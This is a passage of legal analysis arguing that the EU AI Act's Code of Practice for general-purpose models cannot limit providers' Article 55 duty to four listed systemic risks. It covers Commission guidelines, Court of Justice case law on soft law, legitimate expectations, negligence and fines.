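Private parties would find it harder to bring a challenge. A provider would have to show that the act concerned it directly and, depending on the type of act, individually. More importantly, providers would have little reason to complain about a closed list, because it would benefit them. A mental health charity would have a reason, but the list would regulate providers, not charities, and EU courts have long been strict about such claims. A provider could also challenge common rules while contesting a fine. That would help a company fined for not assessing electricity use, but not one that wanted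 to keep a list of four risks.

A closed list could therefore survive for some time if no government or EU institution objected. EU acts count as valid until a court annuls them or declares them invalid, so the Commission would have to respect its own list and could hardly fine a provider for following it. Even a successful challenge might not end this protection at once, because the Court can keep annulled rules in force until new ones replace them, as it did in the sea borders case.

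## Arguments for and against a code narrowing the duty

Even a binding Commission act could not remove risks from Article 55, so a voluntary code can hardly do so on its own authority. Anyone who thinks that the Code narrows the duty therefore has to find the authority in the AI Act itself. The argument would have three premises:

1. Article 56(2)(c) and recital 116 give codes of practice the task of identifying the type and nature of systemic risks.
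2. The Commission found that the Code covers the obligations in Article 55.
3. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with those obligations.

Therefore, a signatory that assesses the four specified systemic risks has met its duty.

Nobody appears to have defended this whole argument in print, but some lawyers and scholars hold parts of it. The law firm RPC advises in *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) that providers who sign the Code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues believe that providers who "sign and abide by" the Code have a presumption of conformity for the parts of the Act that it covers. Both statements are about companies that sign and follow the Code, so neither would help the signatory in the mental health example, which skipped part of it. Any argument below without a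 named author or court is a reconstruction of what a lawyer could say, not a published position.

### Identifying risks and limiting them

Under Article 56(2), the AI Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that codes cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The issues listed for codes to deal with include the "identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks" (point (c)). Recital 116 adds that codes should "help to establish a risk taxonomy", a classification of systemic risks.

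The first premise is therefore true, and it gives the argument some support. Parliament and Council evidently expected codes to identify which risks are systemic as well as how to test for them. People who draw up a classification usually try to make it complete, and this one would be less useful if every provider still had to consult the definition in Article 3(65).

But identifying some risks doesn't exclude others. A list of identified risks would be a limit only if a further rule said that no other risk counts, and Article 56 has no such rule. Its wording suggests the opposite, since "at least" sets a minimum, and a code that only "helps" to establish a taxonomy presumably leaves some of the work to others. "Type and nature" also describes the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1 of the Code better than it describes four particular dangers.

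Elsewhere in the Act, the legislators used lists to decide what the rules cover. Gustavo Gil Gasiola pointed out in Verfassungsblog that the Act classifies AI systems using lists of prohibited practices and critical domains, whereas systemic risk must be assessed against a general definition. The list of critical domains is in an annex to the Act, and the Commission needs a delegated act to change it. It would be strange if Parliament and Council had protected that list in this way but let the drafters of a voluntary text limit systemic risk to a fixed set of risks, through one item in a list of topics.

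The Code's drafting history also counts against treating the four risks as a limit. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), by two researchers at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, traces this history. The second draft separated "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", such as those to infrastructure and fundamental rights. Critics objected that this hierarchy contradicted Article 3(65) and recital 110 and made serious concerns like large-scale discrimination optional. The third draft kept a second tier under a longer name, and the final version dropped it.

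Torchio and Goodger welcome the result and conclude that the Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. This slightly overstates the change, because the Code still singles out four risks and lets signatories use looser acceptance criteria for the rest. But they are right about the main change, which is that signatories must now analyse whether risks such as major accidents or harm to mental health are systemic. Earlier drafts only suggested that signatories might consider these risks. The drafting history can't settle what the Act means, but it makes it harder for a signatory to claim that it thought the Code covered only four risks.

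### What reliance on the Code demonstrates

The Commission found that the Code covers Article 55, as the second premise states. However, it assessed the whole Code, including the open process in Measure 2.1, so its finding doesn't support the argument's conclusion about a company that carries out only part of the Code.

The third premise is also true, since Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes "to demonstrate compliance" with the obligations in paragraph 1. But demonstrating that one has met a duty is different from deciding what the duty is. A passport is evidence of citizenship, but a passport issued by mistake does not make its holder a citizen, because nationality law determines who is one. In the same way, Article 55(1) and Article 3(65) determine which risks a provider must assess, and Article 55(2) concerns how it can show that it did so.

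This distinction would matter less if following a code were conclusive proof of compliance, because a provider that followed it could then prove compliance even if its duty were wider than the code. Commentators disagree about whether following a code creates a presumption of compliance. Hacker and colleagues favour a presumption, while Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), another law firm's briefing, denies that there is one. The wording of Article 55(2) and the recitals to the 2026 amendments support Mishcon de Reya's view. Even a presumption could be rebutted.

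The argument is much stronger if its conclusion is only that a signatory meets its duty by carrying out the entire Code, including the search for other systemic risks. The duty would then depend on whether the signatory searched properly for systemic risks, not on whether it found them all. The Act probably requires something close to this anyway, since a provider can hardly have a duty to assess dangers that no competent provider could have foreseen.

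The improved argument and Article 55 still lead to different results when a signatory makes a mistake of law. A signatory might look properly for risks, find evidence of mass discrimination, and reject the risk because it reads "specific to" too narrowly. It would have complied under the improved argument but breached Article 55 by failing to assess a systemic risk it knew about. So even this version would narrow the duty slightly, and it would not protect a company that assessed only the four specified risks.

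### Legal certainty and fines

A provider that breaches Article 55 can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Defenders of narrowing can reasonably ask how a company can avoid such a fine when the duty rests on a definition as broad as the one in Article 3(65). Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty and turns systemic risk into a flexible legal category. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, criticises unclear and redundant terms in the definition, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, writes that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

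None of these scholars concludes that the duty covers only four risks, but a provider's lawyer could use their criticisms to argue that it does. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing people for something that was not an offence when they did it. EU courts infer from this principle that the law must define offences and penalties clearly. The four specified systemic risks are much clearer than the definition of systemic risk, so the lawyer would ask the court to treat them as the only risks a provider can be fined for failing to assess.

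The Court of Justice has been fairly tolerant of broad prohibitions. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), a consultancy challenged a fine that the Commission had imposed on it for organising cartel meetings, although it did not trade in the cartels' products. It argued that it could not have foreseen that the ban on anticompetitive agreements applied to a firm like itself. The Court disagreed. It held that the principle of legality allows courts to clarify the law gradually if the result is reasonably foreseeable, and that it expects businesses to take professional advice about the risks of their activities. EU law also bans the "abuse" of a dominant market position. The Court does not treat the law's list of examples of abuse as exhaustive, and the fines can be far higher than those under the AI Act.

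A signatory would also find it hard to argue that a risk was unforeseeable if the Code told it to consider that risk. Appendix 1.1 includes public mental health, discrimination and privacy among its examples. The signatory's lawyers might still doubt in good faith that such a risk is systemic.

Article 49 has more force where the law has two reasonable meanings. If a signatory examined discrimination, adopted the narrow reading of "specific to" on good legal advice, and recorded its reasons, a large fine would seem unfair. The Act already allows for this, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The Commission could decide not to fine this signatory and still require it to assess discrimination from then on. Legal certainty is therefore a good argument for leniency towards companies that make honest mistakes but a poor one for reducing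 the duty, since a court can prevent an unfair fine without deciding that discrimination falls outside Article 55.

### Proportionality and the division of labour

EU law must not impose greater burdens than its aims require. Searching for every possible large-scale harm could become very expensive, and the cost would weigh more on a small European developer just above the compute threshold than on Google. If nearly all the serious danger came from the four specified systemic risks, the money might be better spent on those.

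In the third draft, the drafters kept fundamental rights in the second tier for a related reason. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, they explained that companies use general-purpose models for many purposes that the developer doesn't know about, so responsibility for fundamental rights should lie with downstream providers, the companies that build products using those models. This makes some sense, because a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications can test for discrimination among its own customers, while the model's developer may not know that the bank is using it.

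These are good reasons for a provider to devote less effort to some risks than to others, and Article 56(2)(d) expressly calls for proportionate measures. But proportionality does not justify dismissing a risk without looking at it, because a provider can't know how much effort a risk deserves until it has some idea of how serious the risk is.

The Act also does not leave fundamental rights entirely to downstream companies. Fundamental rights are among the five interests in Article 3(65), and Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the "use" of a model as well as from its development. Some problems are visible only to the developer. If a model rates identical job applications lower when they carry foreign names, thousands of employers might each notice a small difference or nothing, but the developer can find the pattern by testing the model once. In the mental health example, the signatory runs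 the chatbot itself, so it has no downstream company to leave the assessment to.

### Whether reliance would become worthless

Companies that signed the Code accepted outside evaluators, regular reports and other commitments that the Act does not spell out. They can fairly complain if the Commission treats these commitments as irrelevant and assesses the companies from scratch. Article 55(2) would seem to have no purpose if relying on a code gave them nothing.

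Even if the duty stayed as wide as the definition of systemic risk, providers would still have an accepted method and good evidence for every risk they had assessed.

The complaint also assumes that the Commission would be demanding more than the Code does, which is wrong for a signatory that never looked for other systemic risks. That company committed itself to look for them in Measure 2.1, so the Commission would be holding it to the text on which it claims to rely. The complaint is more persuasive for a signatory that followed every measure and made a defensible judgement, and a court should be slower to find fault with that company.

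The Act's rules on fines suggest that the legislators did not think following a code would always satisfy Article 55. Article 101(1) requires the Commission to take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine. If following a code guaranteed compliance with Article 55, a signatory that followed it would never need this provision. However, the provision could still apply to companies that kept only some of their commitments, so this evidence is not decisive.

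### The case against narrowing

The most obvious objection is that a non-binding text cannot amend a regulation. Only Parliament and the Council can change Article 55, and only through the EU's legislative procedure. Martin Ebers relied on a similar principle when he criticised the third draft of the Code in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In his view, the Code may explain what the Act requires but may not change it.

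Ebers worried about the opposite problem, that the draft added duties Parliament and Council had never adopted, such as the use of external evaluators before release. But his principle that drafters may not add duties missing from the Act implies that they may not remove duties it contains either. His position is also useful evidence because he denied that the Code could change what the Act requires, even though he expected it to become part of EU law and to create a presumption of conformity once the Commission had approved it by implementing act.

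Defenders of narrowing can reply to this objection that the Code needs no power of its own if Article 55(2) lets it narrow the duty. Harmonised standards work this way, since private bodies write them and the law attaches consequences to them. The objection therefore succeeds only if the wording of Article 55(2) gives codes no power to define the duty.

A constitutional argument also supports reading Article 55(2) narrowly. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice annulled decisions about a scheme for scrap metal because the authority in charge had delegated too much discretion to private bodies. The Court allowed authorities to delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not broad policy choices. Deciding that AI companies may ignore mass discrimination or harm to mental health would be a broad policy choice, and independent experts drafted the Code. The Commission did review their work,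 so the parallel isn't exact, but its task was to check whether the Code covers the duty, not to choose how wide the duty should be. EU courts prefer interpretations that avoid a conflict with the treaties, and treating codes as a way to prove compliance easily avoids this one.

A further objection is that providers' duties would depend on whether they had signed the Code, although Article 55(1) applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk. If the Code reduced the duty only for signatories, OpenAI, a signatory, would have to assess four risks, while Meta would have to assess every risk in the definition if it had a comparable model. If the Code reduced the duty for everyone, Meta would benefit from a text it had refused to sign.

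If signing the Code narrowed a provider's legal duty, the consequences would become stranger over time. According to the European Commission, signatories can withdraw at any time, and it will invite them to sign each updated version. A provider's duty could therefore grow just because it withdrew. After an update, two signatories with identical models might have different duties because only one had accepted the new text.

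Defenders of narrowing could reply that the law often treats companies differently if they have accepted different burdens. That is a good reason for differences in supervision, such as fewer requests for information, but even those are controversial. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reported that two lawyers at the firm William Fry warned in July 2025 of a "two-tier system", because signatories would have a grace period while others would face immediate legal risk. They were criticising unequal enforcement of the same duty. If the duty itself varied, the inequality would be much greater and would last as long as the Code did.

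The last objection is about the Act's purpose, which includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Three of the four risks the Code lists have little to do with rights such as privacy or equal treatment. Hacker and colleagues find almost no reference to fundamental rights in the list, apart from limited overlap with harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns more generally that wide discretion for providers and industry involvement in standard-setting could "dilute constraints" on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. The European Parliament and Council also explained in recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus that they wanted to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection".

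The purpose of the Act is a good reason to resist a closed list of risks, because such a list would be least useful when a danger appeared that its drafters had not expected. But arguments from purpose rarely decide a case alone, and the Act also aims to support innovation. A company that concentrates on biological weapons may also prevent more harm than one that divides its staff among twenty subjects, though it can concentrate on one risk without ignoring the others.

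### How the Court of Justice treats soft law

Lawyers call recommendations, guidelines and similar texts soft law, because they guide conduct without binding anyone. The Court of Justice has not ruled on codes of practice under the AI Act, but three of its judgments show how it might approach them.

In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), a man who had worked in Belgium sought compensation for a hand condition. The Belgian fund for occupational diseases refused because the condition was not on the national list. The Commission had recommended that member states adopt a European list of such diseases and compensate workers who could prove that their work had caused an unlisted disease. The Court held that these recommendations could not create rights for individuals to enforce in national courts, but that national courts had to consider them, especially where they helped to interpret national measures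 that implemented them or where they were designed to supplement binding EU provisions.

*Grimaldi* partly supports each side. A court deciding whether harm to mental health is a systemic risk should consider the Commission's opinion on the Code, and it would probably look at the Code too. If the definition is unclear, those texts could influence the result, but the court would not have to follow them. The recommendations in *Grimaldi* could not by themselves extend a closed list of diseases, and it would be surprising if a voluntary code could by itself make an open definition of risk exhaustive.

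*Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19, 2021) concerned European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers. A French banking association argued that the Authority had exceeded its powers. The Court reviewed the guidelines even though they were not binding. It held that the Authority could issue guidelines only within the limits the EU legislature had set, and that judges must check strictly whether it had stayed within them. Otherwise, an agency could upset the division of powers between the EU institutions by issuing formally optional texts. The Court upheld these guidelines because they fell within the Authority's task.

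The judgment suggests that EU bodies may use soft law to fill in detail, even detail companies dislike, as long as the legislature gave them that task. Under the AI Act, the Commission's task is to assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55. If the Commission used its assessment to approve a narrower duty, a challenger could argue that it had exceeded its task. The Code's voluntary status would not prevent the Court from examining that argument.

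*Expedia* (C-226/11, 2012) is closer to the present question, because it involved soft law that appeared to narrow a broad prohibition. The Commission had published a notice saying it would treat agreements between companies with small market shares as too minor to breach the EU's competition rules. The travel company Expedia argued that its joint venture agreement with the French railway company SNCF fell below the threshold. The Court held that the French competition authority could still act against the agreement, because the notice did not bind national authorities.

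The notice therefore left the prohibition as wide as before, but the Court accepted that the Commission had limited its own discretion by publishing it. Under the AI Act, the Commission, not a national authority, supervises the models, so a provider may have some protection if the Commission goes back on a promise, even though the promise cannot change the law.

### Where specifying becomes narrowing

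A code does not have to repeat the words of the AI Act. Article 55 is vague, so someone has to decide what counts as adequate testing or a significant impact. If every attempt to answer such questions were an unlawful narrowing, codes would have no purpose.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. A park keeper who allows bicycles is settling an uncertain case, but letting in lorries would change the rule, even if the keeper called it a clarification.

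The same test works for Article 3(65). A code specifies the duty if a provider that follows it will still assess every risk that clearly meets the definition, and narrows the duty if it lets the provider skip one of those risks. For example, drafters could suggest that harm to mental health normally has a significant impact if it affects at least 50,000 people in the EU. Others might prefer 20,000, but the Act gives no figure, and 50,000 is a reasonable way to make it more precise. A threshold of 50 million would narrow the duty, even though the rule has the same form, because it would exclude disasters that anyone would call significant.

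This test works well for matters of degree but less well when a provision has two distinct meanings, as "specific to" does. A code could adopt the narrow reading and call this a clarification, and the Court of Justice might later agree. But the Court decides what a law means, and it gives the Commission much less latitude on questions of law than on technical assessments. The Court's interpretation normally applies from the date the provision took effect. If the Court chose the wide reading, a provider that had followed the code would have been in breach all along, although it would have a good defence against a fine.

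A non-binding text can narrow the duty in practice if nobody challenges it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* gives a possible example. It attributes the exclusion of ESM3, the protein-design model, partly to ambiguities in the Act and partly to a "narrowing interpretation" in the Commission's guidelines. The Court could reject that interpretation, but until it does, the model's developer has little reason to comply with Article 55. The four specified systemic risks could have a similar effect if companies and the AI Office came to treat them as the only ones providers must assess.

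Earlier codes did not always risk narrowing a legal duty. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* places the AI code in a tradition that includes the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation. No EU law at the time imposed a general duty on platforms to limit disinformation, so that code could only add to what they had to do. The AI code, by contrast, interprets an existing duty, so its drafters could narrow it.

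### A revised code with only four risks

The existing Code doesn't fully test these arguments, because it includes a search for other systemic risks. Suppose that a 2027 revision deletes this search and commits signatories to assess only the four specified systemic risks. A signatory complies fully, but its chatbot then damages the mental health of several hundred thousand people, and the evidence shows that abilities found only in the most advanced models caused the damage. The harm meets every condition in Article 3(65), even on the narrow reading.

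The Commission would first have to decide whether the revised code was adequate, but a finding of adequacy would not support the narrow duty. The test under Article 56(6) is whether the code covers the obligations in Article 55, and "cover" could mean two things. If a code must deal with the whole of each obligation, the revised code fails because it leaves out part of the duty to assess systemic risks. If it only has to contain something about each obligation, such as assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, the revised code might pass, but passing this easier test would not show that assessing four risks is enough.

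The drafters could defend their list by claiming that no other risk currently meets the definition, but that would become false when a new model created a fifth systemic risk, as the chatbot in this example did. They could also ask the AI Office to look for new risks and update the list every year. This would be better than a permanent list, but Article 55 gives the duty to the provider, which knows its own test results and users' complaints long before the AI Office does. A risk that appeared in February might go unexamined until the next update.

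If the Commission approved the revised code anyway, the signatory would be in a much stronger position than the company in the original mental health example. It would have done everything the code required, and the Commission would have publicly declared the code adequate. Nobody could accuse it of ignoring part of the text it relied on. The remaining objection is that the code lets a provider demonstrate compliance with the duty but does not define the duty.

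That objection should still succeed. The harm met the definition, the Act required an assessment, and neither the drafters nor the Commission had the power to remove that requirement. If a competent provider would have foreseen the harm, the signatory would have breached Article 55(1)(b). A fine would be hard to defend, because the signatory could deny negligence and might also argue that the Commission had given it legitimate expectations. But those defences would protect it only from punishment for past conduct, and it would still have to assess the risk.

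A more careful revision could keep the list short without misleading anyone, by stating that the code covers only four risks and that signatories must meet the rest of Article 55 by other means. The Commission already accepts a similar arrangement from xAI, which signed only one of the code's chapters. Under this revision, signatories would have a detailed method for the four risks but would have to design and defend their own search for any others.

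## The Commission's guidelines and the protection of providers who rely on the Code

A provider that breaches the AI Act can still have a good defence against a fine. EU law sometimes stops an authority from punishing conduct that it had led people to think was acceptable, and the Act allows fines only where a provider was at fault. A signatory using either defence would have to start from what the Commission has told providers about its enforcement plans. The Commission's fullest statement of those plans is in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, about two weeks before the Article 55 duties began to apply.

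### What the Commission has promised signatories

The guidelines do not support limiting the duty to four risks. In the passage on systemic risk, the European Commission quotes the full definition in Article 3(65) and adds no list of risks. It also distinguishes the guidelines, which deal with the scope of the duties, from codes of practice, which set out measures that providers may use to comply. On the Commission's account, then, the Code does not set the limits of a provider's duty.

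The Commission's promises to signatories concern enforcement. Its guidelines state that, for providers that adhere to a code it has assessed as adequate, it will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". It expects signatories to be open about their measures and says they will benefit from "increased trust" as a result. In its invitation to sign the Code, it offered "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". The Commission does not promise in either text that a signatory will escape a fine or that it will overlook a breach of Article 55.

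A provider that opts out of a chapter, as xAI did, cannot rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance "in that respect". The guidelines don't address a company that signs a chapter but skips one of its measures without telling anyone. Such a company should not be able to rely on the Code for that measure, since it would be odd to treat it better than one that opted out openly.

Providers that don't adhere to the Code have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's. These providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The same reasoning could justify extra questions to a signatory if, for example, its Model Report doesn't explain how it looked for risks to public health,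 since the AI Office would know as little about that subject as if the company had never signed.

The Commission was more lenient during the first year. In its answers to questions about the guidelines, it said that the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment at once. From 2 August 2026, however, it would enforce "full compliance with all obligations". The signatory in the mental health example released its model that autumn, so this leniency did not apply to it.

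A company that signed only recently might also argue that the European Commission extends good faith to signatories that need time after signing and sets no end date. But the Commission gave the Code's recent publication as its reason. Its example of slow work was cybersecurity, and a company doesn't need a year to add mental health to a list of risks to consider.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines. In May 2026, their official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the original text. Parts of that text are now out of date, such as its description of the approval of codes by implementing act, a procedure that Parliament and Council abolished in July 2026.

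The further guidance from 2026 consists mainly of short notes on the Commission's websites. The most useful is the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026). It calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the Office discusses a provider's risk assessment with the company, and it may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. Soares reported that, shortly before enforcement began, a Commission official similarly spoke of "constructive dialogue" with providers.

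A signatory will therefore probably hear about the AI Office's doubts, and have a chance to act on them, before it faces a fine. But it has no right to this, because the binding rules on fining proceedings, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), do not require a dialogue first. The rules also contain no special defence for companies that relied on a code. A company would have to raise its reliance in its written reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, which it has at least 21 days to submit.

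The Code also does not affect the Commission's responsibility to issue guidance on the Act, including on concepts that appear in the Code, according to the European Commission's Service Desk, which answers questions about the Act. The Commission would consider issuing such guidance rapidly if large-scale irreversible harm were imminent. If guidance named harm to mental health, a signatory that still ignored the subject would be in a much worse position, because Measure 2.1 commits signatories to considering relevant information from the AI Office.

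### How far the guidelines bind the Commission

Since the guidelines are not binding, a court could interpret systemic risk more broadly or narrowly than the Commission does. But the Commission calls them the interpretation "on which it will base its enforcement action", and EU law holds the Commission to such statements to some extent.

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), about a cartel of companies that made insulated district heating pipes. The Commission had calculated their fines using guidelines it adopted after the cartel had ended. The Court held that such guidelines are rules of practice, not rules of law that bind an authority in every case, but that the Commission may depart from them in an individual case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. An institution that publishes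 such rules "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion", the Court explained in a passage quoted by Smulders (2009). If it ignores them, it may breach general principles of law, including the protection of legitimate expectations.

The Court applied this idea to state aid in *Kotnik* (C-526/14, 2016). The Commission had announced that it would normally approve government rescues of banks only if shareholders and certain creditors bore part of the losses. Slovenia passed a law that followed this approach, and investors who lost their money challenged it. The Court held that the Commission's announcement did not bind member states, which could still propose rescues that did not meet its conditions. But the Commission had limited its own discretion and in principle had to approve a rescue that met them.

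These judgments concern discretion, meaning choices that the law leaves to the Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can choose which providers to investigate first, whether to impose a fine and, within limits, its size. It has no discretion over whether a provider has breached Article 55, because that depends on the meaning of the Act. The guidelines can therefore restrict how the Commission treats a signatory, but a signatory that omits something Article 55 requires is still in breach.

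Suppose the AI Office sent OpenAI and Meta the same long questionnaire about every part of their risk assessments, without looking at what OpenAI had already submitted under the Code. OpenAI could object that the Commission had abandoned its promise to focus on adherence to the Code. The Commission would need a reason, such as a run of serious incidents or a whistleblower's report, though not a very elaborate one. Without one, a court might annul the request, but the AI Office could then ask again with a proper explanation.

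The signatory in the mental health example could not make this objection, because the search for other systemic risks is part of the Code. If the AI Office monitored adherence as the Commission promises in its guidelines, it would check whether the company had carried out this search. The Commission would therefore be following its guidelines if it investigated the omission.

The guidelines are more useful to a company that considered a risk and rejected it on the narrow reading of "specific to". That company could point out that the Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. If the Commission later adopted the wide reading and fined the company for its earlier decision, the company could complain that the Commission had changed its position. The complaint would be stronger if the Commission had clearly chosen the narrow reading, but its description mostly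 repeats the Act's words without settling what they mean.

Signatories also can't expect the guidelines to stay the same, because the Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw them for reasons such as new judgments and enforcement experience. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court accepted that the Commission could apply its new fining guidelines to an old cartel, because companies should have expected that it might raise fines. But that case concerned the size of a fine for conduct that had always been illegal. It would be much harder to justify punishing a company for conduct that the Commission's published interpretation had clearly permitted at the time.

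### Legitimate expectations in the mental health example

A legitimate expectation is a legally protected belief about how an authority will act, based on good grounds that the authority gave. In *Kotnik*, the Court of Justice repeated the usual test that the competent authorities must have given the person precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from authorised and reliable sources. The investors failed this test because the Commission had never assured them that it would keep approving rescues without requiring losses from creditors like them, as it had in earlier cases.

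An assurance also can't override clear legislation. In *Agroferm* (C-568/11, 2013), the Danish authorities had paid a company subsidies for using sugar in a product that did not qualify under EU rules. The Court held that the company could not rely on legitimate expectations against an unambiguous provision of EU law, even though the authorities had made the mistake.

The company in the mental health example would have to take its claim through each part of the test:

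1. **The source.** This part is easy. The Commission adopted and published the guidelines, and it is the authority that enforces Article 55.
2. **Precision.** The company needs an assurance that it would not face a fine for leaving out harm to mental health, or at least for assessing only the four specified systemic risks. The Commission promised only to focus on adherence and to show more trust. An authority can focus on one thing and still act on another.
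3. **Absence of conditions.** The promise applies to providers that adhere to the Code, and this company did not carry out Measure 2.1. The Commission also states in the guidelines that it will always have to assess the specific facts of each case.
4. **Consistency.** The Commission has consistently said that it will enforce all the obligations from August 2026. When enforcement began, the European Commission mentioned threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks, which makes it harder to claim that it had encouraged companies to stop at four.
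5. **Compatibility with the law.** An assurance that providers need to assess only four risks would conflict with the general definition in Article 3(65). An assurance about mental health alone might not, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether such harm is specific to high-impact capabilities.

The claim fails at the second and third steps, so meeting the others would not help the company. A signatory that had completed the whole process would pass the third step but still lack a precise assurance about the risk it rejected.

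Providers are more likely to get precise assurances in the compliance dialogues. Suppose the company had raised mental health with the AI Office, and the Office had replied in writing that the company need not treat harm to mental health as a systemic risk for this model. The Commission might dispute whether the official had authority to give that assurance. But the AI Office's acts are legally the Commission's, and the Act is unclear enough that the letter would not openly contradict it. The company would therefore have a serious defence against a fine for the period before the Commission changed its position, provided it had given the Office complete and accurate information.

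The AI Office's silence would not have the same effect. If the Office received a Model Report that never mentions mental health and raised no objection, the company could not treat this as approval, because the Office has few evaluators and may not have examined the report closely.

Even a favourable letter would not protect the company from every legal challenge. The Commission used to send companies "comfort letters" saying it saw no reason to act against their agreements under competition law. In *Guerlain* (1980), the Court of Justice held that such letters did not prevent national courts from reaching a different conclusion. A family that sued a chatbot's provider over psychological harm could likewise argue that the AI Office had been wrong. The Commission expressly limits its guidelines to the AI Act and excludes other EU laws, including those on liability.

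### Whether reliance on the Code excludes negligence

A provider without a legitimate expectation may still argue that it was not at fault. The Commission may fine a provider only if it finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently (European Commission, *Article 101*, official text as it stands after the July 2026 amendments). The signatory in the example did not set out to break the law, and its best argument is that it honestly believed it had to assess only the four specified systemic risks.

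The Court of Justice rejected a similar excuse in *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013). Austrian freight companies had agreed on prices for transporting small consignments. An Austrian court had treated the arrangement as a minor cartel that national law allowed, and a law firm had advised that it was permissible. The arrangement still infringed EU competition law, and the companies argued that they should not be fined for an honest mistake. The Court held that neither the law firm's advice nor the national decision excused them. A company acts intentionally or negligently if it "cannot be unaware" that its conduct is anticompetitive, whether or not it knows it is breaking the competition rules.

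The Court has also used almost the same test outside cartel cases, for fines under the GDPR, in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), which concerned a German property company that had kept tenants' personal data. The AI Act uses the same words, "intentionally or negligently", so the Court is unlikely to be much more forgiving under that Act.

On that test, the company in the mental health example was negligent if the harm was a possible systemic risk that a competent provider would have foreseen. The freight companies at least had a court decision in their favour, whereas the Code that this company had signed pointed it towards public mental health. The company was wrong about the law when it believed that only four risks mattered, and reading the Code would have corrected that mistake. It also doesn't help the company that nobody there thought of the risk, because negligence includes failing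 to notice what a careful company would have noticed.

In this respect, signing the Code makes the company's position worse. A non-signatory might argue that its own method gave it no reason to consider mental health. That argument would be weak, because the Code is public and the Commission encourages non-signatories to compare their measures with it. But a signatory couldn't even make that argument without admitting that it didn't follow its commitments.

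*Schenker* is a less reliable guide for a signatory that considered discrimination, excluded it as a systemic risk on the narrow reading of "specific to" in Article 3(65), and explained this in its Model Report. The Austrian court had no power to declare an arrangement lawful under EU competition law, so its decision was a poor basis for assuming that an arrangement was lawful. The Commission, by contrast, has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it has found the Code adequate. Price agreements between competitors are also a familiar infringement, while no court has interpreted that phrase in Article 3(65).

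The Commission could still argue that this signatory knew the law was uncertain and chose the reading that required less work. That criticism would be fair if the company had only looked for reasons to avoid testing. If it had tested the model, taken advice and told the AI Office which reading it used, it is hard to see what more a careful company could have done. Such good-faith reliance should exclude negligence, even if the Court later preferred the wide reading. Under *Schenker*, however, legal advice alone would not be enough.

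The Commission can also avoid this question by finding an infringement without imposing a fine, since Article 101 provides only that it "may" impose fines. It did this with Motorola in 2014, when it found that the company had abused its patents but noted that the EU courts had not yet ruled on the issue. The Commission may be less lenient once an issue is no longer new. In 2003, it fined the consultancy AC-Treuhand only €1,000, because penalising a firm that merely helped to organise a cartel was new, but in 2009 it fined the same firm €348,000 over other cartels. The first signatories to misread Article 3(65) can therefore probably expect more leniency than later ones.

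### How commitments under the Code affect the fine

Article 101 mentions codes of practice only as a factor in setting the amount of a fine, alongside the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Under the GDPR, adherence to an approved code is also relevant to whether an authority should impose a fine at all. The narrower wording of Article 101 suggests that signing the Code normally lowers a fine but does not by itself remove fault. How carefully a company followed the Code can still be evidence of whether it was negligent.

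The guidelines are slightly less favourable to providers than the Act. Under Article 101, the Commission "shall" take account of commitments "made" in codes. In the guidelines, the Commission writes that it "may" treat commitments "implemented" in line with an adequate code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. The Act prevails, so the Commission has to consider a signatory's commitments in every case. It can still decide how much weight to give them, and it would be reasonable to give little weight to a commitment that the signatory did not keep.

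The company in the example may therefore get some reduction in its fine for good work on weapons or cyber offence, even though its breach concerns a different risk. That work shows that the company took Article 55 seriously, and it makes the infringement less grave than a complete failure to assess systemic risk. But it did nothing to protect users' mental health, which the company never considered. A large reduction would also give signatories less reason to assess risks other than the four the Code specifies.

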